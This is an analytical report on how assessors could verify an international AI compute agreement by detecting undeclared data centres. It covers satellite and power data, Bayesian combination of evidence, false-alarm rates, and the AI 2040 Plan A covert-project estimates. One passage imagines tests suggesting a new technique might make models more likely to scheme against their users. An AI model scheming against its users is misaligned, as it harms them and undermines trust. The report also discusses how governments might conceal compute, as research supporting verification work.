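| Source | What it measures | Whose cooperation it needs | What causes false alarms |
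|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, construction, cooling and power equipment | Nobody's | Warehouses, factories, data centres without AI chips |
| Electricity records | How much power a customer uses, and how steadily | The power company's, unless a foreign agency obtains the data secretly | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, hospitals |
| Permits and company documents | What someone plans to build or says they have built | That of the authorities and firms that publish them | Changed plans, publicity |
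| Suppliers' records | Deliveries of cooling units, generators and other equipment | The suppliers' or their governments' | Hospitals and factories that buy the same equipment |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What people have seen or know | The witnesses', and for interviews usually the host government's | Honest mistakes, grudges, invented stories |
| Intelligence | Payments, communications, vibrations | That of the agency that holds the information | Secret projects that have nothing to do with AI |

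### What satellite images show

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. The features vary between countries. In China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations are often inside buildings.

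An analyst needs images with pixels of 50 cm or less to recognise this equipment. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so even at the lowest price, one pass over a country the size of Spain would cost about $7.5 million. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-metre pixels, which are too coarse to show fans but fine enough to show cleared land. A 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, covers 100,000 square metres, or about 1,000 of these pixels. An assessor could therefore watch for cleared land in the free images and buy detailed ones only for suspicious plots.

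Epoch AI did a similar search after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts found a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. However, they knew which county to search. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch and better at tracking construction, because a building site changes visibly for months while a finished building hardly changes. An assessor would therefore be more likely to find a site built after the agreement began than one already running.

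Even very sharp images can mislead. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) checked the addresses of large American data centres against images with 3 cm resolution. It warns that the images may be out of date, and that an address may belong to another building on the same campus.

Infrared images can help show whether a site is in use. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. The same report says satellites probably cannot distinguish AI data centres from others.

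### Searching images by computer

Analysts cannot look closely at every building in a country, so software would have to make the first selection. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) does this with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts).

This is weak evidence for a dividing line at 10 megawatts. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 megawatts the sample contained. If there were ten, a program that misses a quarter of large sites would find all ten about 6% of the time. They also give no false-alarm rate, which largely determines whether a national search is practical. If Country A had 50,000 large buildings and the program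 wrongly flagged 1% of them, the assessor would have to check about 500 false leads as well as the thirteenth data centre.

A newer test, *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), gave less encouraging results. It measured how well seven general-purpose image models recognise different types of infrastructure. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real data centres that a model finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. For data centres, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, while a baseline with random features scored 0.29. A model that scores 0.5 might find half of the data centres and be wrong in half of its alerts. Only a simple final step was trained on top of each model, so a program built specifically to find data centres could do better.

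### Epoch AI's catalogue

The largest public search for AI data centres is Epoch AI's catalogue, launched in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100e, which it puts at roughly 15% of the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten still used that figure in July 2026, but the catalogue has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

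Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news, social media and other databases, and sometimes comes across one while looking for another. It then studies satellite images, permits and company documents. If it doesn't know how many chips a site holds, it estimates the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment, from the cooling equipment:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

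The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they mistook another kind of cooling equipment for cooling towers, and the model gave an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

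To estimate computing capacity from power, an analyst also has to know or guess the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. At these ratios, 100,000 H100e would need about 210 megawatts with Huawei's chips and about 85 with those in Colossus 2. A site with less efficient chips is therefore easier to find, but an analyst who guesses the wrong chip could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two or more.

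The 46% is not the chance that Epoch AI would find a hidden data centre, because the catalogue concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, many of which their owners advertise. Epoch AI acknowledges that the sites below 100 megawatts it has not covered could together hold a significant amount of computing. Only three of the 86 sites in the September version were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The catalogue would therefore be more helpful for assessing the United States than China.

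An assessor with a country's declaration would have an advantage over Epoch AI, because the assessor could remove every declared site from such a map and ask the government to explain the rest.

### Electricity, permits and suppliers

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity at some times of day than at others, while a data centre's use is high and nearly constant. A power company can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it may have other customers with similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite official American data on 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts, and add that smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also run around the clock. Electricity records can therefore draw attention to a building but cannot identify it as an AI data centre.

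The records also belong to the power company, and a government that is hiding a data centre has no reason to let the company share them unless an agreement or energy-reporting law requires it. Wasil and colleagues suggest that other countries could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices to measure grid activity.

Permits are often more detailed than electricity records. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the documents list the number and power of the generators. This gives a rough idea of the site's peak demand, though the largest AI data centres increasingly have too little backup power to run at full capacity. Many authorities elsewhere don't publish permits, so not finding one online is poor evidence that nobody is building a data centre.

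Permits and announcements also describe plans, which can differ from what is built. xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the same month, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation judged that the steel was still only nearing completion in August. Analysts could check these claims against images only because they already knew where the sites were.

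*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) used machine learning to pick out AI sites from public records on data centres, including their power capacity, cooling and how much computing equipment each rack holds. Few sites have public evidence of AI use, and the others may still be AI sites. The study therefore treats its model as a way to choose sites for closer examination, not to settle whether they are AI sites.

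Data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking component suppliers' public statements and private records for signs of hidden sites. This would need the cooperation of many more companies than tracking chips does, and it would produce more false alarms because hospitals and hotels buy some of the same cooling equipment. A cooling order would be unusual at 100 megawatts but not at 1 megawatt.

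### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

An insider may know that a building contains AI chips, who uses them and what for, none of which images can show. Wasil and colleagues count employees, contractors and local residents as potential whistleblowers, and propose legal protection designed for the AI industry. A resident might notice the construction and noise but not know what the building is for. A technician might know this but face prison for revealing it.

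The Iranian exiles who exposed Natanz gave inspectors a place to check. A vague report that Country A has "a secret AI project" would be much less useful to an assessor.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about a site. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in a year would be about 87% with 200 such people and about 18% with 20. Real chances are not independent, because a government that frightens one employee into silence will probably frighten the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect less information about smaller sites, which employ fewer people and attract less attention.

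Inspectors could also interview staff instead of waiting for someone to come forward. Interviews at declared firms might reveal that a team has moved to an unknown site, or that chips have left a building. This method depends on the government letting employees speak freely, and a denial from someone who fears punishment is weak evidence.

Intelligence agencies can look for payments as well as buildings. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would cost $3.8 billion, a 10-megawatt site $380 million and a 1-megawatt site $38 million. It is hard to keep billions of dollars of spending out of every budget and bank record, but $38 million could pass as the cost of an ordinary building project.

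Other kinds of intelligence are less suited to a national search. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that most of the traffic in a training run stays on the data centre's internal network, so an agency that intercepts outside communications would see little of it. Sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, but only near the site, so they can help only to confirm a suspicion about a particular building.

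*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year. These ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and most of them are low-confidence.

### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how well these methods would work for sites of four sizes. The last column assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.

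| Size in H100e | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Others with a similar steady load | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Large cryptocurrency mines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, large hospitals | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses | Much less often |
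| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized American businesses | Not from its appearance or power use |

A site produces heat in proportion to its power, so a small enough site needs no special cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site needs only the kind of chiller found on the roof of a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt data centre fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

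The number of similar electricity users grows at the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, a small minority of the customers who use that much power.

The 3% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because 3% of a million smaller buildings is 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a data centre's cooling towers are tall and stand on the ground, unlike the small rooftop units on other buildings. But some large data centres lack such towers. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious external fans, although such a building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

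Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e rests on a single analysis by Clymer. Smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. But the Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings without clear visual signs. 10 megawatts is therefore probably an optimistic detection limit for public satellite images.

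Deliberate concealment makes all these estimates less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site with 100,000 H100e difficult to hide, but they do not think an assessor could completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They say this is the part of the problem they investigated too little. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged underwater sites a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement.

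The value of a search depends on the compute threshold in the agreement. A single site large enough to violate Country A's limit of 100,000 H100e is well within the size range that satellite images can detect. Satellite images and electricity records would be almost useless under the much lower limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Tracking chips or searching for sites

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because developers can split a training run across many small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 megawatts, the same as 5,500 American homes. According to the report, a government that already has the chips would probably be able to hide sites of this size.

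It also argues that data centres are too broad a target. More than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to non-AI work, so inspectors would spend much of their time at sites with no AI chips. Some of these sites run classified government networks, and governments would resist inspections of them. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips.

These are good reasons to track new chips, but tracking from the factory cannot locate chips that left it before tracking began. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, a one-year delay would raise the number without a tracking history to about 50 million. Most would be in sites that their owners had no reason to hide, and governments could register these. For the rest, the assessor would have to use chip balances to estimate how many are missing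 and searches to find them. The report concludes that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and data centre construction, and urges governments to begin tracking existing chips early.

Better algorithms keep reducing the computing that a forbidden model needs, so the first search would have to find sites smaller than the agreement's first threshold suggests, even if tracking were perfect from then on. Suppose the search found every site above 10,000 H100e, a tenth of Country A's limit. At the threefold yearly decline in the computing needed, the search could rule out a violation at a single hidden site for only about two years, and for less time if several smaller sites worked together.

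## Combining many sources into one national judgement

At the end of the year, the assessor's chip balance for Country A has a gap of 80,000 H100e, which measurement error could explain. The assessor has also searched satellite images, electricity records and equipment suppliers' records for an undeclared data centre, and found nothing. It does not know whether the thirteenth data centre exists, but it must still give other governments a judgement about the country as a whole.

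### Experts, probabilities and agreed phrases

The IAEA uses consistency analysis, in which experts follow up on anything that does not fit a country's declaration. In Country A, they would start with the chip gap, because it is the only result that conflicts with the declaration, and ask the suppliers and the government to explain it. This method shows where the evidence disagrees and what to check next, but not how likely the experts think a hidden site is or how much each result influenced them. It can also lead experts to give too much weight to evidence that merely fits the declaration. For example, finding nothing in the electricity records is equally consistent with Country A having no hidden site and with it having one that runs on its own gas turbines.

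Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence. The assessor first states how likely a hidden site was before the search. It then estimates how likely the search result would be if the site existed, and how likely if it did not. With probabilities written as odds, so that a 10% chance becomes 1 to 9, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a hidden site, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. If a search would miss half of all real sites, finding nothing has a ratio of 0.5 and halves the odds that there is a hidden site.

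A government that disputes one of these assumptions can substitute its own figure and see how the result changes. But the result does not show how good the figures are. A miss rate measured on 500 known sites looks the same as a guessed one, and nobody has a list of hidden AI data centres to measure on. The formula also leaves out whatever the assessor did not think of. If Country A's firms are training a forbidden model on chips they rent abroad, even an accurate probability of a hidden site at home would not account for it.

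Intelligence agencies usually publish graded phrases instead. Since 2015 an American directive has tied seven phrases to ranges of probability. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, and "almost no chance" means 1% to 5%. Analysts can also state low, moderate or high confidence, which describes the quality of their evidence. An agency with only one source might judge that a hidden site is very unlikely, but with low confidence.

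Without fixed ranges, people attach different probabilities to the same words. In 1951 American analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Fixed ranges reduce this problem, but they do not show how analysts reached their judgement. Analysts can also have high confidence and be wrong, as they were in the 2002 estimate on Iraq.

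| Method | What readers can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency analysis | Which facts conflict with the declaration, and how the experts resolved each conflict | How likely a violation is, and how much each fact counted |
| Bayes' rule | The starting assumption and the weight of each piece of evidence | Whether the numbers are measurements or guesses, and which possibilities nobody considered |
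| Graded phrases | How likely the violation is and, separately, how good the evidence is | The reasoning, and disagreements that fall within one phrase's range |

An assessor could use all three methods. Consistency analysis is good for producing leads, graded phrases suit a public statement, and Bayes' rule can test whether that statement follows from what the experts believe. Of the three, Bayes' rule shows most clearly where such a judgement can go wrong.

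### Three searches that find nothing

Suppose there was a 10% chance at the start of the year that Country A had a hidden site. This figure is invented, and so are the chances in the table that each search would miss a real site. Assume for now that no search reports a site that isn't there.

| Search | Chance of missing a real site | Chance of a hidden site after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | | 10% |
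| Satellite images | 50% | 5.3% |
| Electricity records | 40% | 2.2% |
| Suppliers' records | 70% | 1.5% |

Out of 1,000 countries like Country A, 100 would have a hidden site. Satellite images would miss 50 of these sites, electricity records would miss 20 of those 50, and suppliers' records would miss 14 of those 20. The searches would also find nothing in the 900 countries without a hidden site. Of the 914 countries where the searches found nothing, 14, or about 1.5%, would have a hidden site.

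None of the three searches is very good, yet together they reduce a 10% chance to 1.5%. That reduction is valid only if the searches fail for unrelated reasons. If the government put the chips inside an old aluminium smelter, that one disguise would defeat all three, because satellite images would show no new building, the power company would see the same steady load as before, and suppliers would see a factory ordering industrial cooling equipment.

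If a common cause like this makes all three searches fail together 40% of the time, they miss 40 of the 100 hidden sites instead of 14. They find nothing in 940 countries, and about 4.3% of those have a hidden site, nearly three times the earlier share.

Together, the three searches can miss at most 40% of sites, because the electricity records alone miss only 40%. At this extreme, the other two searches find no sites that the electricity records missed, so the chance of a hidden site is 4.3%, the same as with the electricity records alone. Searches can also complement each other. A site with its own gas turbines does not appear in the power company's records, but the turbines may be visible from above. If each search tended to catch what the others missed, the chance of a hidden site would fall below 1.5%.

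An assessor should therefore prefer a new source with different weaknesses to a better version of one it already has. A whistleblower hotline that misses 60% of sites is worse than the satellite or electricity search, but disguising a site as a smelter does not stop an employee from talking. If the hotline's failures were unrelated to the disguise, hearing nothing from it would lower the chance from 4.3% to 2.6%.

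The assessor should expect shared blind spots, because a government that wants to hide a data centre will learn how the assessor searches and choose a disguise that defeats every method. Repeated clean results can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because a site that escaped the first year's searches by being inside a smelter will probably escape the second year's too. If the three searches were independent of each other and from year to year, a second year of finding nothing would reduce the chance of a hidden data centre from 1.5% to about 0.2%, but the actual reduction is probably smaller.

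The assessor can add the chip balance to the same calculation. If Country A is hiding 100,000 H100e, the assessor would expect a gap in the balance of about 100,000, and if it is hiding nothing, a gap of zero. With a standard error of about 62,000 and errors that follow a bell curve, a gap of 80,000 is about 2.2 times as likely if the hidden site exists as if it doesn't. This raises the chance of a hidden site from 1.5% to 3.3% if the searches were independent, and from 4.3% to 8.9% if they share the smelter problem. In the second case, a year of work would have lowered the assessor's estimate only from 10% to about 9%.

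The graded phrase "almost no chance" covers both 1.5% and 4.3%, so a reader could not tell from it whether the searches were independent. An agency could convey the difference only by lowering its stated confidence.

### What an alarm is worth

If the three searches are independent, a system that raises an alarm whenever any of them finds something would detect 86% of hidden sites. Suppose it also raises a false alarm for 5% of countries with no hidden site.

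Out of 1,000 countries like Country A, 100 have a hidden site and 86 of these set off the alarm. Of the 900 countries without one, 45 set it off too. An alarm is therefore right in 86 cases out of 131, or about 66%. If Country B has only a 1% chance of a hidden site to begin with, the system would raise about 9 correct alarms and 50 false ones for every 1,000 such countries, so an alarm there is right only about 15% of the time.

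| Chance before the search | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 66% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.15% |

Where hidden sites are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of an alarm more than catching more sites does. If the system caught every site but still raised false alarms in 5% of honest countries, an alarm in Country B would be correct about 17% of the time. If it still caught only 86% of sites but the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, an alarm would be correct about 46% of the time.

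Adding sources tends to increase false alarms, since each source is another chance for a mistake. Three independent sources with false-alarm rates of 1.7% each would have a combined rate of 5%, as in the example, while ten would have a combined rate of about 16%. The risk also accumulates over time. At 5% a year, an honest country would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years, if one year's mistakes did not affect the next.

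A second alarm from an equally good, independent system would raise the chance in Country B from 15% to about 75%. But if both alarms come from the same tip, which analysts call circular reporting, the chance stays at 15%. For example, an exile group might tell a newspaper about a secret data centre, and a friendly government might then pass the newspaper's story to the assessor as intelligence. A milder version of this problem weakens Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, because its two calculations share some of their cases.

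*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, expects AI to make technical intelligence collection cheap and to flood the information environment with disinformation and noise. It argues that this will make human agents more important. An assessor would then face more false alarms and more copies of each one, and would have to trace every report to its origin before counting it.

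### The same alarm in two countries

Country A and Country B could object to being treated differently. The same system raised the same alarm in both, yet the assessor thinks Country A is probably hiding something and Country B probably isn't, only because it held different beliefs about them before it saw the evidence.

Sometimes this is reasonable. If Country A has a million AI chips and Country B has a few thousand, an alarm about a 100,000-chip data centre in Country B is more likely to be a mistake than the same alarm about Country A. Giving both countries the same starting probability would not remove the error. If the true chances of such a data centre were 10% in Country A and 1% in Country B, an assessor that used the average of 5.5% for both would put each at about 50% after an alarm, which is too low for Country A and too high for Country B.

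The starting figure could reflect reputation or politics. An assessor dominated by Country B's allies might start Country A at 10% because it is Country B's rival. Critics of the State-level concept feared this kind of discrimination, and the IAEA never publishes a starting probability for them to dispute. An explicit figure would at least let Country A ask for the reasons behind it.

The assessor could also report the strength of the evidence separately. In both countries, the alarm is about 17 times as likely if there is a hidden site as if there is none (86% divided by 5%). That ratio does not depend on the starting figure, so an agreement could require the same first response in every country to any alarm above a certain ratio. The assessor could set the starting figures from technical facts alone, such as the number of chips and the local power supply, much as the IAEA's acquisition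 path analysis leaves out a country's intentions.

How reliable a judgement must be depends on the action it would support. A 15% chance of a hidden data centre justifies a letter asking for an explanation, and probably a visit. Even a 66% chance is too low for a public accusation, because about one in three such accusations would be false.

### Which sources could come first

Baker and colleagues, Wasil and colleagues and others started from AI and asked what an inspector could measure, whereas Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, started from the IAEA. She examined 24 tools the agency uses to evaluate countries and looked for an equivalent of each in AI, for both model development and computing. She considered only which tools would be useful, not whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

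Krawec credits much of the IAEA's success to comparing information across its three streams. Her version for AI would compare open sources, voluntary disclosures, and third-party activities such as inspections, measurements and compute monitoring. She judges each tool by how complex it would be to build, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready.

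| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A public database of news, research, patents, company announcements and chip shipping information | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish more about their models, for example how much computing they used, known misuse and results of adversarial testing | Medium | It depends on the firms' willingness |
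| Physical Inventory Listing | A confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre | Low | It needs a central body that can demand the list |

The first of these might take little labour, judging by the IAEA's database. Software collects new items twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and uses AI to predict how relevant each one is to safeguards. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items by hand.

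The database is the most feasible tool but the least useful for finding something that Country A wants to hide. Krawec expects its coverage to be incomplete, and a government that builds a secret data centre will try to keep it out of the news. The database could still help the other work take less effort, because the assessor could use it to choose which sites and companies to ask about. An inventory would supply the figure for declared stock needed for a chip balance.

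The streams may also be less independent than they look. If a developer announces a new cluster of 50,000 chips, the database will collect the announcement and a dozen news stories about it, and the developer will repeat the number in its voluntary report. All of these come from a single claim by the developer. A database for AI would therefore need to record where each claim came from as well as who published it.

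Voluntary reports also differ from the IAEA's first stream because most of what a country gives the IAEA is a binding declaration, and the government is responsible if it is false. In Krawec's version, the reports come from firms that choose what to include. A firm that leaves out a data centre has broken no promise, and nobody has declared anything on the country's behalf.

### How much a country could hide under Plan A

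In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan recommends a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development, let each other check their data centres and delay superhuman AI until 2040. It also estimates how much computing power a government could hide from the other side. Timewell (2026) reports that an author named Halstead led the work on this estimate, and that the group was still correcting its website in late September, so the figures may have changed since publication.

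Plan A starts from the premise that most AI computing is easy to account for. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as claiming that about 99% is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because the biggest sites are hard to hide and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. If they missed 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025, that would be 300,000 H100e, equal to the capacity of three of Country A's hidden data centres.

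The covert-project analysis assumes that China runs its effort well and begins diverting chips one year before the deal, and that the American government carries out the plan competently. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation. One of the plan's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5%. When the plan came out, the median amount was 1.5 million H100e, before allowing for the chance of later detection.

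This estimate measures how much China could hide, so it does not directly give the chance of finding a project. It also depends on what counts as unambiguous. The United States might have strong suspicions much earlier, as the IAEA did in several countries, and still be unable to convince anyone else. The group reports that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and that they remain very uncertain. It thinks the United States could hide about as much as China, but it has studied that case less closely. An international assessor would have to study both countries equally well.

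If assessors account for 99.5% of 20 million H100e, 100,000 remain unaccounted for, enough for one hidden data centre the size of Country A's. Plan A's scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, and assessors would then have to account for 99.95% of them to rule out a hidden data centre of the same size.

Plan A accepts this because declared projects would have far more computing than a hidden one. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while declared AI research uses around 100 million, 200 times as much. The hidden project would fall further behind as the declared ones grew. However, Plan A would also publish most AI research, so the covert team could use methods discovered by others. One author estimates a risk of about 20% over the first ten years that a covert project would overtake the declared ones, or come close enough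 to force other countries to respond.

How large a hidden project must be to matter therefore depends on the agreement. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wrote that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain one if governments had dismantled chip production and nobody else had large clusters. Another thought espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project in the second case. That figure is a personal guess about a different policy, so it does not estimate the chance of detection under Plan A.

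### Who decides what the evidence means

Even a good estimate has to persuade people who may not want to act on it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains a lot about making computing visible but almost nothing about how governments would settle a disagreement over what they see. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI models to keep learning after release. American experts consider this dangerous but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree on a ban.

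The critique compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can detect it too. A warning about dangerous AI would more likely come from a panel of experts who often disagree. The comparison applies best to judgements about whether a model is safe. Whether a building contains 100,000 undeclared chips is a more factual question, which inspectors can answer once they get inside. Until then, they have only something like the 66% alarm in Country A, and two governments could reasonably disagree about how to respond.

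A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The co-author argued that transparency would still improve on today's situation, even if governments had to deal with each case as it came. This is a fair defence of transparency, but it leaves open whether a national judgement would lead to any action.

Delay is another problem. A participant in the discussion of the announcement imagined an American regulator with 200 employees receiving complaints that an Indian company had left important details out of a paper. By the time the regulator started talking to its Indian counterpart, European and American firms had probably copied the technique. A month later, tests suggested that it might make models more likely to scheme against their users, and the warning took another month to reach a president who was busy with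 other crises. All of this could happen even if the monitoring worked. Plan A's appendix on how the deal could fail includes similar cases, in which regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee or a leader decides to race ahead and dares other countries to stop him.

An agreement could remove some of this discretion by setting the early steps in advance. For example, it could require Country A to answer questions within 30 days if an alarm exceeded a certain strength, and to admit inspectors if its answers were unsatisfactory. Governments would still argue over how strong the evidence was and what to do if Country A refused.

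In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that verification cannot work without trust. The parties would have to trust the first declarations of computing capacity, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes, and each side would have to believe that the other would not use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that the plan's own assessment lists essential work on inspections and reliable reporting as not started or behind schedule, although the scenario has near-total accounting in place within about three years. He prefers to begin with narrow obligations and limited inspections.

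His point about first declarations matters especially when combining evidence, because a false one can distort several sources at once. Suppose Country A leaves 100,000 H100e out of its first declaration, and the assessor accepts that declaration as its opening stock. Every later chip balance will then close, since all the new chips are where they should be. Inspectors will find the declared number at each site, and the government's yearly reports will match both. All three results would be clean, but they would all depend on the same false number.

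An assessor that starts from zero and adds up sales records avoids this problem but has to trust the chip makers, who have less reason to lie about Country A than Country A does. The makers also treat their customer lists and order books as business secrets, so the assessor would have to persuade or oblige them to share these records.

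## Secrecy and other barriers to information

An assessor of Country A would need chip makers' order books and other records, and might not get them. Koopmanschap and Barten studied what an assessor could detect but left out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. They acknowledge that these obstacles may stop an assessor before any technical limit does.

Some information does not exist because nobody recorded or kept it. If one of Country A's firms deleted the logs of a training run in 2024, inspectors cannot recover them from the chips. Electricity data would not replace the logs, because even detailed power readings from inside a data centre cannot yet reliably show what kind of work it is doing (Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). An agreement can only require firms to keep better records from now on.

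Other information is scattered among organizations that do not share it. Suppose Country A's customs office has a record of a small trading company importing 10,000 servers with eight AI chips each, a power company supplies 80 megawatts to what it believes is a warehouse, and the tax office has a claim for depreciation on $2 billion of equipment at the same address. Each record looks routine, but together they would probably explain the 80,000 H100e missing from Country A's chip balance. Someone would need the authority to compare the records, and privacy or tax law may forbid the comparison.

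Commercial secrets are a different problem because the holder knows it has the information and wants to keep it secret. A cloud company knows which developer rented which chips and for how long, but it could lose customers if competitors found out. Records of what the chips ran are even more sensitive, since they can contain a developer's methods and its users' data.

Governments also keep military and intelligence secrets. In April 2026, Google reportedly signed a classified agreement to supply AI models to the Pentagon for classified work, according to Fudan University. An assessor of the United States would want to know how much computing this work uses and where, but the Pentagon would have strong reasons to withhold that information.

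An assessor should report which of these barriers it met. A government that has no logs is in a different position from one that withholds them, even though both leave the same gap in the evidence.

### What proof of compliance can reveal

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which evidence that a country is keeping an agreement can also make that country less secure. Records of a training run could reveal how a developer designs its models. Chip counts show how much computing a government could use in a crisis, and an enemy could use a list of addresses to choose targets.

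On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond the point in dispute, and how much the other side already knows. Declaring the address of a 100-megawatt data centre does a country little harm, because rivals can see the site from orbit, but declaring the address of a 1-megawatt military site would give away a real secret. Still, Baker notes that nearly all countries agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where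 their nuclear weapon bases were. Both countries could deter an attack on those bases, so a weaker country might be less willing to follow their example.

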